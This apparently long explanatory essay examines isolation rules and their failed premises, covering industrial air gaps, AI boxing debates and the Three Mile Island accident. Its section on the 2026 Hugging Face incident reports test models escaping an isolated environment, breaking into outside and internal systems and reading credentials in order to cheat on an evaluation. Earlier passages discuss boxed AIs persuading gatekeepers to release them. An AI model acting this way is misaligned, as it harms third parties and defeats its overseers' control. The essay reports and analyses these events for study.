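| Firewall | Both ways, if the traffic fits a set of rules | Get in through a permitted connection or a mistake in the rules |
| One-way link, or "data diode" | In one direction only | Read what comes out, if the link points outwards, but send nothing in |
| Virtual network | Over shared equipment, with software settings keeping the traffic apart | Change the settings, if he takes over the equipment |
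| Air gap | By hand | Nothing, unless someone carries his software across |

NIST, the US standards agency, says in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that firewalls are usually the main protection for *operational technology*, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. A one-way link suits a power station that only needs to report its output to head office, because an attacker who takes over head office's computers can't use the link to send commands to the station.

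A virtual network is the arrangement most easily mistaken for real separation. It has its own name and its own box on the diagram, but its traffic runs through the same switches as other networks' traffic. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) calls such controls "minimally effective" and accepts them only as a temporary measure.

### What a true air gap stops

An attacker on another continent can keep probing a plant connected to the internet with almost no effort. If the plant has a true air gap, he can't use even a stolen password from there. He has to recruit or trick someone who works at the plant, get his software onto a drive or laptop that someone will carry in, or tamper with equipment before a supplier delivers it. Each takes more effort than sending an email, and most carry a greater risk of arrest.

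An air gap can't protect a network completely, though Microsoft's *Mind the air gap* describes policy-makers who believe it can. *Air Gapping*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that insiders can still make mistakes or attack the system deliberately. ISA's *The Air Gap Myth and Reality* adds that a plant can buy equipment that an attacker compromised at the manufacturer. Researchers have also shown that isolated computers can leak data to nearby receivers through stray signals.

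### Networks that were not separate

In May 2011 Sean McGurk, who ran the US government's cybersecurity operations centre, told Congress that in hundreds of assessments of private companies, his department had never found a control network separated from the company's business network. There were 11 direct connections between the two on average, and up to 250 in extreme cases (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Cybersecurity*, 2011).

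McGurk's figures are good evidence that air gaps were rare among the companies inspected. They are weaker evidence about other companies, because those inspected had asked for help, and an owner whose plant really is isolated may have less reason to ask. If inspectors had chosen even 200 sites at random and found no air gaps, it would be unlikely that more than about 1.5% of all sites had one. McGurk also didn't say how many of the companies believed they were isolated, so his figures can't be used to estimate how often owners were mistaken.

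At least some operators who believed their systems were isolated were probably mistaken. Tofino Security's *SCADA Security* describes a conversation between Eric Byres, an industrial security specialist, and an engineer who wasn't worried about malware because his turbine controls were "completely isolated". When Byres asked how he applied patches, the updates that fix software flaws, the engineer said he didn't.

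Byres became the best-known critic of air gaps by arguing that a modern plant needs files from outside. For example, a consultant may send new control logic to fix a fault that keeps stopping production, the program that displays the manuals may need a security update, or the laboratory may have a better recipe for the product. If the owner unplugs the network cable, staff will bring these files in on USB drives and laptops, which are just as easy to infect and harder to track.

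In *SCADA Air Gaps*, Byres later explained that he objected to the belief that anyone can truly isolate a control system, not to firewalls or one-way links. Some manufacturers had come to a similar view. Siemens recommended an air gap in a 2011 security notice about one of its controllers, then removed the advice a few months later.

Digital Bond's *Air Gaps Dead, Network Isolation Making a Comeback* (2011) replied that the most sensitive control systems still use true air gaps, and that one-way links give other plants most of the benefit. Both sides had a commercial interest, since Byres's company made industrial firewalls and the reply's author had just joined a maker of one-way links.

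Part of the dispute is about what "air gap" means. Under Shirey's definition, an engineer who carries a USB drive into the plant is using the air gap in the normal way. The drives therefore don't prove that air gaps are a myth, but they do show that the turbine engineer was wrong to rely on nothing getting in.

An air gap can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. ISA warns that an employee may switch on a communication link by mistake. Suppose a plant makes 20 changes to its equipment each year, and each has a 1% chance of creating a connection that nobody notices. After ten years, there is about an 87% chance that at least one such connection exists, although the plant's documents may still describe the network as isolated.

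### Malware that crossed by hand

In 2008 malware got into the US military's classified networks after someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The malware spread unnoticed through classified and unclassified systems. Lynn (2010), then deputy secretary of defense, revealed the incident in *Defending a New Domain*. *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010) reports that Lynn considered it the most significant breach ever of US military computers.

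According to another Pentagon news report, *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict*, the infection happened when someone used a thumb drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. Lynn said that until then "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated". The military took nearly 14 months to remove the malware, according to Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*.

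Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency, but some insiders doubted this, as the Brookings title indicates. If they were right, the incident is more worrying for anyone who relies on an air gap, because it would mean that malware can cross one even when nobody has targeted the network behind it.

Stuxnet, by contrast, was a deliberate attack. The malware, which became public in 2010, reached centrifuges in Iran on a USB drive and damaged them. At the hearing where McGurk testified, Dean Turner of the security company Symantec called it the first publicly known threat to target industrial control systems.

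Stuxnet also shows how much effort an attack on an isolated system can take. RAND (2024), a research organisation, reports that Stuxnet used at least four "zero-days", flaws that a software maker doesn't yet know about. A single zero-day can sell for $10,000 to $2.5 million. The attackers might have needed some of these flaws to attack a connected plant too, but most criminals couldn't carry out an operation like this.

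These two cases show that malware can cross an air gap, but not how often it does. When an air gap leads an attacker to choose another target, there is usually no incident to record, so failures are much easier to count than successes.

### Old software and few alarms

The Australian guidance warns that isolated systems can fall behind on patches and be harder to monitor from outside, and that infected drives become a greater risk. Many sites scan each drive on a dedicated machine before anyone takes it inside. But the scanner may also miss updates during isolation, and then it won't recognise the newest malware.

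The air gap is only one reason for late patches. NIST explains that plants have to test a patch before installing it, in case it stops the equipment or makes it unsafe. Some plants run almost continuously and have few chances to install patches, and some old machines can't take new ones at all. Connecting such a plant to the internet would expose it to more attackers without necessarily getting it patched much sooner.

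Late patches leave known flaws open to criminals who do get into the network. RAND cites SamSam, ransomware that attackers used between 2015 and 2018 to exploit flaws that had been public since 2010–2012.

In 2026 AI models find software flaws faster than before, and both defenders and attackers can use them. This increases the pressure to patch air-gapped systems more often. If researchers publish two new flaws a month in a plant's software and the plant installs patches once a year, it has 12 known, unpatched flaws on average. If AI doubles the rate of discovery, the average rises to 24. The plant can get back to 12 by patching every six months, but its staff must then carry patches across the gap twice as often, and each delivery is another chance to bring in malware.

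A remote attacker can't reach any of those flaws while the air gap holds. They matter once malware gets across, because the software is old and few people are monitoring it. The turbine engineer's belief in isolation may have been a blind spot of this kind, if it was the reason he didn't patch. One conversation isn't enough to tell, since he might also have neglected patches on a connected system.

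### Isolation as one layer of several

Official guidance still recommends isolation, but not as the only defence. NIST describes five layers of defence: management, physical security, network security, hardware, and software. Isolation belongs to the network layer. The layers are meant to ensure that no single failure lets an attacker through, so an isolated plant still needs locked cabinets, patches, and careful control of software. NIST adds that safety may sometimes require physically separate equipment, not just separation by software settings.

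The US military drew a similar lesson from 2008. *Lynn: Cyberspace is the New Domain of Warfare* says the Pentagon realised it couldn't rely on passive defences and developed a more layered approach.

In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other agencies joined Australia in issuing the *CI Fortify* guidance, as WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026) reports. The guidance calls physical isolation "the most effective form of protection" for vital systems. The agencies ask owners to build the ability to disconnect in a crisis and keep working alone for an extended period, but they do not tell every plant to stay disconnected all the time.

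Isolating systems requires planning in stages. In the guidance's invented example, an electricity company first blocks remote workers from its control systems, then blocks remote access from its own offices. Next it cuts all links between the office and control networks, then the less important links between control networks. Finally it isolates its vital systems completely. The company can stop earlier if the threat doesn't justify the disruption of going further.

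The plan works only if the control network has its own equipment. If it depends on an office server to check passwords or set its clocks, cutting the connection could stop the plant. The agencies therefore distinguish *separation*, which means sharing no active equipment, from *isolation*, which means being able to disconnect and keep operating.

An owner who waits for a crisis may disconnect too late to keep an intruder out. Crowell's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* reports that CISA tells owners to assume attackers will already have some access to the control network. Earlier guidance, described in CSO Online's *Dismantle implicit trust in OT networks, CISA tells critical infrastructure operators* (2026), tells them to judge each access request by who is making it and why, and not to trust it just because it comes from inside.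 Disconnecting can cut off the intruder's remote control and give staff a chance to rebuild, but any malware left behind may keep running.

RAND's 2024 report applies isolation to AI companies, where the aim is to prevent theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that encode its abilities. Isolating an AI system during tests is a different problem. The report describes five security levels. The highest is meant to withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states, and it requires a "completely isolated network" for all weights except those in use to serve customers.

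Isolation is only a small part of what that level requires. Everyone who enters needs supervision, guards routinely inspect devices, and strict limits on data transfer stop even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. Staff may not connect an outside device even to fix a critical fault. RAND calls for eight independent layers of security, compared with four at the level below. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet meet this standard.

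RAND interviewed 32 experts, who disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the third level would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's most important operations. The recommendation therefore rests on expert judgement rather than on a record of AI companies preventing theft by isolating their networks.

Isolation also can't protect everything an AI company wants to keep secret. Model weights are often terabytes in size, so a company can store them in one place and watch for copying. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the know-how for building better models is spread across code, documents and people's heads. An employee can give some of it away in a short conversation.

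### What the owner has to keep checking

An owner who wants to go on calling a network air-gapped has to check several things regularly, most of which the Australian guidance covers:

- **Connections.** The owner needs a current list of every link to the protected system, including wireless links, cloud services and the remote access that suppliers use for repairs. Staff should update the list whenever they change equipment.
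- **Shared equipment.** The protected network shouldn't share switches, routers or servers with other networks, and nobody should be able to control its backup power from the office network.
- **Unauthorised devices.** RAND recommends searching the premises for these routinely, from its third security level upwards.
- **Working alone.** Staff should practise isolating all the vital systems together, because a test of only some of them may miss a hidden dependency.
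- **Drives and laptops.** Someone has to control what staff and contractors carry in, and keep the scanning machine up to date.

Software can do part of this work by regularly trying to reach each network from the other and alerting staff if it succeeds. Like the carbon monoxide alarm in the house with the generator, it warns people when the premise has failed. But it can't detect an infected drive in a contractor's pocket, so the owner still needs someone at the entrance to check what people carry in.

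## "Never connect it to the internet" as a rule for AI

A power station's air gap protects it from outside attackers. Some of the first people to worry about very capable AI wanted to use isolation to contain the AI itself. They imagined running a machine smarter than its makers on a computer with no network connection, and called this keeping an AI "in a box".

*AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a mailing-list post, sets out the debate as a dialogue. One speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single channel to the programmers, who would let the AI out once they were convinced it was safe. The other replies that a smarter-than-human AI would talk them into letting it out.

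Yudkowsky then tested this in private chats, where he played the AI and a volunteer played the "gatekeeper" who could release it. After two games, he wrote rules for future ones. The gatekeeper must keep talking for an agreed time, preferably at least two hours, but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The AI player can't offer real money, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words doesn't count. Neither player may reveal what they said.

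According to *AI-box experiment*, a wiki article, Yudkowsky won both games in 2002 but lost two of three later ones, in which opponents bet up to $5,000. Three wins in five games is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%, and Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal". Still, his policy was to play only people who said they couldn't imagine an AI persuading them, and even one win is some evidence against that claim. The rules made the AI's job easier than it might be in a laboratory, because a single gatekeeper had to decide without consulting friends.

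In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea in *Thinking inside the box* and were mostly pessimistic. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) describes a general consensus among researchers that nobody could keep a powerful AI confined. It quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless", since a system that lets no information out can't give anyone answers.

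The same paper reports a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. This matters less than it may seem to, because a laboratory has to judge only one system and can keep it boxed whenever it is unsure. An air gap also doesn't depend on predicting what the program will do.

### Tegmark's list

The physicist Max Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an opinion piece for TIME, condensed what he called "conventional past wisdom" into a list of things not to do with powerful AI:

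- **Don't teach it to code**, because this helps it improve itself.
- **Don't connect it to the internet**, so that it learns only what it needs to help people, and not how to manipulate them or gain power.
- **Don't give it a public API**, the interface that lets outside programmers build a model into their own software, because some of them will misuse it.
- **Don't start an arms race**, because competitors will put speed ahead of safety.

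Tegmark's point was that the industry had already broken all four rules.

His internet rule is meant to limit what an AI learns, whereas the box was meant to limit what it can do. But a model can learn about manipulation from a stored copy of the web without ever being connected. Disconnecting GPT-4 from the internet in April 2023 would have put it back in a box without removing what it had already learned from web pages in training.

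The actor George Takei brought the list to a wider audience in *Four Don’t Dos That We Already Did With AI*. He first repeated the four rules without Tegmark's reasons, then explained them in his own words. He worried that connecting an AI to the internet would make it enormously powerful by giving it access to so much information, and that someone malicious might hijack it.

People can therefore agree on "never connect it to the internet" while trying to prevent different things. Those who fear the AI will escape need a sealed computer, those who fear what it will learn need to filter its training data, and those who fear hijacking need to control which strangers can reach it.

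### Does harm need the internet?

The rule is meant to keep an AI from escaping. The argument for it is that an AI can do harm only through some channel to the outside world, and the internet is the widest such channel, so an AI without internet access is safer.

An AI can hardly do harm without some channel to the outside world. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an extreme case in which the computers are buried in a dozen metres of concrete and nobody is allowed near them. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) considers putting the AI in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Both works point out the same drawback, that nobody benefits from an AI that can't affect anything.

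Somebody has to read the AI's answers for it to be useful, and that person is a channel too. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) considers an "Oracle", a boxed AI that only answers questions, and warns that even if the box is perfect, a sufficiently skilled Oracle might trick or persuade its controllers into giving it more control. The paper's model assumes that at least one possible answer would lead to the Oracle's release, and that release earns the Oracle the highest possible reward. The paper then looks for designs that remain safe and useful under these assumptions.

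Yudkowsky and Soares argue on their companion page that the AI doesn't even need to persuade anyone to release it. Suppose it may talk to only one person, Alice, and its makers hope to get new technology from it. Alice will have to carry out many steps she doesn't fully understand, because the AI is designing things no human could. Even if she never agrees to release it, it can act through her.

This is a strong objection to using a boxed superintelligence as an inventor. It is weaker when people can check an answer without trusting its source, as with a mathematical proof that a computer verifies step by step, or when the AI can say very little. An AI that can only pick one of 16 listed diagnoses sends four bits of information per answer, which is far too little for a persuasive argument, but it could still kill the patient by picking the wrong one.

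The internet lets an AI act faster and reach more targets than any other channel. An agent online can take more than one action a minute for a whole weekend, against computers anywhere, without anyone's approval. Anything a boxed AI proposes has to wait for Alice, who may refuse. But a channel's speed and reach are a poor guide to how much damage one message can do. A two-page design for a new chemical is a tiny amount of data, and a company that manufactures it could spread the harm worldwide.

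The rule holds in a limited form. Disconnecting a model from the internet removes its fastest way to do harm, but also some of its usefulness. How safe the disconnected model is depends on what people do with its answers.

### How companies stopped following the rule

Companies had begun giving language models web access well before Tegmark wrote his list. VentureBeat describes three early examples. Meta's BlenderBot 2.0 looked up current information on subjects such as films, Google's LaMDA checked its statements against web sources, and OpenAI's WebGPT used Bing to answer questions.

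In December 2021, OpenAI announced WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that typed commands into a text-only browser to search, follow links and quote passages. GPT-3 often made things up when people asked about obscure facts, and OpenAI hoped that letting it look up the answers would help. The model had to cite its sources so that people could check what it said. People preferred the best version's answers to those of OpenAI's human demonstrators 56% of the time.

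The model didn't have full web access, but its searches and clicks could have side effects. OpenAI judged that GPT-3 was not "anywhere near capable enough" to exploit these dangerously, but said that the risks would increase as models improved and that it was working on safeguards.

Following a link should only fetch a page, but on a badly built site it can delete a file or log somebody out. Yudkowsky anticipated a similar risk in his 2002 rules. He wrote that a real AI could obviously escape using "input-only" internet access, which lets it request any web address. WebGPT's access was narrower because it could follow only existing links.

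The announcement alarmed some AI safety researchers. They regarded keeping an AI off the internet as the most basic precaution, and OpenAI had abandoned it while training was still shaping the model's behavior. They feared that rewarding models for what they do online would teach later, stronger ones to act on the world in ways nobody could supervise. Others replied that GPT-3 was too weak to be dangerous and that the line between safe and unsafe models had to be drawn somewhere.

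Jacob Hilton, who led the project, answered the concern in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*. He argued that as models improve, they need less access to cause harm, so restrictions must be severe to make much difference, and severe restrictions hamper research. He preferred to assess the risks before each project and monitor the models. Early experiments would reveal problems while the stakes were still low and help laboratories learn to handle them. But he suggested that training models on tasks that require real-world side effects was a "bright line" that needed careful thought before anyone crossed it.

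Critics drew the opposite conclusion from Hilton's first point. They said that if a little access is enough to do harm, a laboratory should give less of it, even if that means giving up a lot. Some defenders of WebGPT went further and said the rule could backfire. They argued that a weaker model with web access can often do the same job as a stronger model without it, so a company that refuses to connect its models may build stronger ones to compensate. If one of those escapes, the damage could be worse.

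Much of this disagreement is about timing. The rule does little good while models are too weak to do harm online, and it fails once they can escape any isolation. In between, there may be a period when a model could do serious damage online but can't escape isolation. The rule is valuable then, if laboratories are still in the habit of isolating their models when the period begins. Hilton considered this argument and wasn't persuaded.

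ChatGPT itself was still offline in early March 2023, though many users thought otherwise. *ChatGPT couldn't access the internet* (Willison, 2023) explains that when people pasted in a link and asked for a summary, ChatGPT appeared to have read the page. An ordinary user therefore couldn't tell from its answers whether anyone was following the rule.

Takei dates ChatGPT's connection to the internet to 23 March. Fortune (2023) reports that OpenAI released live browsing in June, then quickly withdrew it because it was bypassing paywalls and privacy settings. By early October, OpenAI had restored browsing and was offering it widely. The problem that led OpenAI to withdraw browsing for those few months had nothing to do with an AI escaping.

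Yudkowsky and Soares write on their companion page that, 15 years earlier, sceptics dismissed their worries by saying nobody would be foolish enough to give a powerful AI much freedom. They observe that companies now do everything they can to connect their models to the internet, because an assistant that can read email and search the web earns more money.

Critics are partly right that the precaution disappeared without a decision. OpenAI did make a decision in 2021 and publicly explained it. But its main reason was that GPT-3 was weak, and OpenAI didn't specify in the announcement what level of capability would make it reconsider. GPT-3's successors became far more capable, and web access became an ordinary product feature.

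### The Hugging Face incident

In 2026, companies still isolated some models, mainly for dangerous tests. That July, OpenAI was measuring how well two models could exploit known software flaws: GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released, and a more capable research model. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI had loosened the safeguards that normally block hacking to see everything the models could do.

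OpenAI ran the test in what it called a "highly isolated environment". The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for information that would help them cheat on the test. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) says Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it learned that OpenAI's models were responsible.

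*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) summarises OpenAI's later technical report. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems and could read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials.

Around the end of May, an OpenAI team had already seen agents going online when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI later conceded that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

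Commentators disagreed about whether to call the agents "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said they had cheated to do what OpenAI asked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, thought the word fitted behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, even if the models had no malicious goals of their own. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, which may have encouraged the agents' behaviour.

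This looks little like the 2002 dialogue, in which Yudkowsky's imaginary AI seeks its freedom and gets it by persuading a person. OpenAI's models were pursuing a test score and got out by attacking software, so no gatekeeper had the chance to refuse.

### Would the rule have helped?

Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who has worked on AI at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI should probably have found a way to air-gap the test, though he didn't know the details of the set-up. With no connection to any outside network, the models could not have attacked Hugging Face from the test environment. In this respect the incident supports the rule, since the models did harm through a network connection, as the rule's supporters had feared.

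Isolation is also less of a drawback in a test than in a product, so the objection that a sealed AI is useless is much weaker here. Customers want an assistant that can send email and search the web, but test designers only need to find out how capable a model is. Staff could load the necessary software beforehand and carry the scores out by hand. This would be slower, and some tests may need a realistic network, but engineers could build one without connecting it to the internet.

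OpenAI, however, thought it was already isolating the models. Its test environment had a limited connection to an internal service, and Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who used to audit systems for nuclear plants, pointed out to Booth that this meant it was not truly sealed off. Like the isolation at many industrial plants, OpenAI's was incomplete, and the rule doesn't help people notice such gaps when they believe they are already following it.

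The rule's wording is also too narrow. It covers only the internet, but the agents did some of their damage inside OpenAI, where they reached the stored secrets. A company could keep a model off the internet and still let it reach the company's passwords. "Connect it to nothing it doesn't need" would cover more, but somebody would have to decide what the model needs.

The incident also raises a problem for Hilton's position. He had expected early access to reveal problems while the stakes were low, and it did, weeks before the break-in. But he had also hoped that laboratories would learn to deal with them, and the staff who saw the alert let the test continue. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company closely monitors agents on its Codex platform but doesn't, by default, monitor the separate system where it evaluates models.

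The same employee said that models had broken out before, and that nobody can patch every route a creative AI might find. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing. These cases show that software barriers sometimes fail against current models. They are weaker evidence about true air gaps, which leave no network connection for a model to exploit.

It is also hard to know how often isolation fails, because companies don't have to report most escapes. According to Booth, laws in California and New York require large AI companies to report a safety incident only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. OpenAI was not legally required to disclose the Hugging Face break-in.

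## "Never let the pressurizer go solid": the Three Mile Island accident

Reactor operators in the 1970s learned never to let the pressurizer, a tank attached to the reactor's cooling system, "go solid" (fill completely with water). On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania followed this rule by cutting the flow of emergency cooling water to a reactor that was losing water through a stuck valve. The reactor overheated and never ran again.

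The fullest account here comes from the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported later that year. The commission is often called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, the mathematician John Kemeny.

### How the plant worked

The uranium fuel in the reactor's core heated water in a closed loop. Pumps pushed this water past the fuel rods and then through steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply of water to make steam for the turbine. The water in the loop was at 500–600°F (260–315°C) and stayed liquid only because the plant kept it at 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi), nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure.

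The pressurizer controlled that pressure. It usually held about 800 cubic feet of water with 700 cubic feet of steam above it, and operators could raise or lower the pressure by heating or cooling that water. The steam also cushioned the system because it compressed easily. When the water in the loop warmed and expanded, some of it rose into the pressurizer and squeezed the steam. Water hardly compresses, so without steam in the tank the same expansion could raise the pressure sharply and damage the system, which is the danger the rule against going solid prevented.

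A relief valve on top of the pressurizer let steam out if the pressure rose too high. If that valve stuck open, operators could close a second "block valve" on the same pipe. If the loop lost water, two high-pressure injection pumps could add about 1,000 gallons a minute.

The core needs water even after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat, at first about 6% as much as fission did. At roughly 2,200°F (1,200°C), the metal tubes around uncovered fuel begin to react with steam. The reaction damages the tubes, releases radioactive material and produces hydrogen. The fuel melts at about 5,200°F.

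### What the water level was supposed to show

No gauge showed whether water covered the core. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains that the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation, so a gauge seemed unnecessary. Operators watched the water level in the pressurizer instead. In *An extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, 1979), Kemeny said they were taught that if the level is high enough, there is enough water, and if it goes too low, the system needs more.

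This was usually right. The loop and the pressurizer have a fixed total volume, so

water in the system = total volume − steam in the pressurizer − steam anywhere else

In normal operation there is no steam anywhere else. A higher level then means less steam in the pressurizer and more water overall.

The rule depended on this last term staying at zero. But if the pressure drops far enough, water boils inside the reactor, and the steam pushes liquid water out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer. If the pressurizer is full but steam fills 2,000 cubic feet elsewhere, the gauge shows the maximum even though the system has 1,300 cubic feet (nearly 10,000 gallons) less water than usual.

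### The first six minutes

At 36 seconds past 4 a.m., with the plant at 97% power, the pumps that fed the steam generators began to stop. Heat built up in the reactor loop, the water expanded and the pressure rose to 2,255 psi. The relief valve opened, as designed. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction.

The pressure then fell, and the relief valve should have closed at 13 seconds, but it stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed.

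At 48 seconds the water level in the pressurizer began to rise while the pressure kept falling. The level rose at first because the operators had switched on a pump that added more water than the valve let out. Then the steam generators boiled dry because closed valves blocked their emergency water supply. The water in the reactor loop warmed and expanded again, which raised the level further.

After two minutes, the low pressure automatically started high-pressure injection at about 1,000 gallons a minute. The water level in the pressurizer kept rising. About two and a half minutes later, operator Edward Frederick shut off one injection pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later told the commission he had thought that "we were soon going to have a solid system".

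About a minute later, the water in the reactor began to boil. Steam pushed more water into the pressurizer, so its level rose again. In response, the operators opened a drain line to remove even more water.

In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons escaped through the relief valve and the drain line, more than a third of the system's capacity. Full injection could have supplied three times the average loss of 320 gallons a minute. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut the injection.

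Injection had started automatically, so the core would have stayed covered if the operators had done nothing. Following the rule led them to switch off the equipment that was protecting the reactor, whereas many of the rules described earlier fail because they omit a danger.

### Two hours of missed signs

George Kunder, who ran technical support for the reactor, arrived at about 4:45. He told the commission he had never seen the pressurizer level go so high while the pressure was low. "They have always performed consistently," he said. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition include long practice with reliable cues. The staff had practised with this cue for years, but only in conditions where the premise held.

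Meanwhile there were other signs of a leak:

| Time | Sign | What the staff made of it |
|---|---|---|
| From the first minutes | The pipe leading from the relief valve reached as much as 285°F, though one procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve | The shift supervisor put it down to leftover heat. The pipe often ran hot because of a small leak |
| 4:11 | An alarm showed high water in the containment building's sump | Frederick didn't know where the water came from, and recommended turning off the pumps that were removing it |
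| 4:20 | The neutron count in the core rose, because steam was displacing water | Nobody recognised the cause |
| Soon after 5:00 | The four main coolant pumps shook badly, because they were pumping steam as well as water | The operators feared damage, and had turned off all four by 5:41 |
| About 6:00 | Radiation alarms went off in the containment building | Managers discussed the plant by telephone, and one asked whether the block valve was shut |

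By 6:15 the top of the core was out of the water. At 6:22, two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve opened, the operators closed the block valve and stopped the leak. The commission couldn't establish whose idea this was. Frederick once credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but also said he and his colleagues could think of nothing else to try.

Even then they did not restore full injection for almost an hour, and they kept it on for only 18 minutes. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core was uncovered, and parts of it may have reached 4,000°F (2,200°C) or more. Steady injection began at 8:26, and water probably covered the core again by about 10:30.

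The commission estimated that the metal tubes of around 90% of the 36,816 fuel rods had failed. In 1979 nobody could look inside the reactor to see how much fuel had melted. Later examination showed that about half the core had melted.

Almost all of the radioactive iodine stayed inside the plant, and the commission expected too few extra cancers for anyone to detect. One projection was 0.7 among the roughly two million people living within 50 miles. The commission estimated the cost at $1 billion or more.

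### The rehearsal at Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, much the same thing had happened at Davis-Besse, a plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. An NRC record shows that the relief valve received nine signals to open and close in 40 seconds and then stuck open. A relay was missing from the valve's control circuit, according to a later NRC study. High-pressure injection started automatically when the pressure dropped to 1,600 psi, but the operators interfered with it, apparently because the pressurizer level was rising.

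Davis-Besse was running at only 9% power, so its fuel gave off much less heat, and the crew closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The event had no serious consequences.

An NRC notice accurately listed the event under "valve malfunctions", but operators at another plant could conclude from that heading that they only needed to check their valves. They also needed to know not to cut the injection.

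Several engineers saw the larger problem. In *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, a memo of 9 February, Dunn (1978), a manager at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote that operators must keep injection at full flow until it could fully make up for the heat coming from the reactor. He warned that at full power an event like the one at Davis-Besse would quite possibly have uncovered the core. An NRC official raised the danger of operator error in January 1978. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, analysed how the water level in the pressurizer could rise while pressure fell, and his work reached both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC.

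None of this produced new instructions for operators before the accident. The Kemeny Commission called the problem a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised and studied safety issues, but nobody carried them through to a decision or told the staff who most needed to know. Frederick and his colleagues were still working with the old rule, even though its premise had already failed in public view and experts had noticed.

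### How much of the blame belongs to the rule

Other investigations attributed the accident to operator error. The commission agreed that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious one, but thought this explained little about the underlying causes.

The instruments were one such cause. The valve light was misleading, and no display showed that the water was turning to steam, so operators had to work this out from the temperature and pressure readings. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, with no way to silence the unimportant ones. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," said Craig Faust, the other operator in the control room. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two hours behind.

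Inadequate training also contributed to the accident. The operators' simulator could not reproduce the conditions they faced that morning, and their courses did not cover accidents in which two systems fail independently. *Three Mile Island Accident*, published by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, lists deficient control-room instruments and inadequate emergency training as the root causes.

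Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 event, accepts in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the Three Mile Island crew made errors, but only after the plant had gone beyond what the industry then understood about such reactors. In his view, their training called for cutting the injection as the level rose. He is hardly neutral, since his own crew had done the same. But that also makes his account more useful, because two crews at different plants misread the same gauge in the same way, which is unlikely if both were simply careless.

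The comparison also shows that the rule alone was not enough to destroy a reactor. Derivan's crew found the leak in 20 minutes, with far less heat in the core. At Three Mile Island the valve stayed open for more than two hours. A light that showed the valve's true position, a gauge for the water level in the reactor or a clear instruction based on Dunn's memo might each have saved the core, even with operators who had learned to avoid going solid.

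A second habit of thought, among regulators and designers, helps to explain why none of these existed. They had prepared thoroughly for what they considered the worst possible equipment failure, the sudden break of a huge pipe, and assumed that a plant that could survive that could survive smaller leaks. But a huge break develops so fast that machines have to respond automatically, whereas a small leak leaves time for people to intervene and make mistakes. By focusing on large breaks, regulators and designers had overlooked operators' training and the design of control rooms.

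Better information was available from a 1974 federal study, which had found that small leaks were much more likely than large breaks and could do as much harm. By the time of the accident, American plants had run for a total of more than 400 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). The Kemeny Commission concluded from the study's figures that an accident like this one should have been expected within that time.

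### Procedures that start from the core

Before the accident, emergency procedures were "event-based," meaning staff had to work out what had gone wrong before they knew which steps to follow. Lochbaum (2016), in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, points out that even when staff made the right diagnosis, the procedures gave little help if the equipment they relied on was broken or unavailable.

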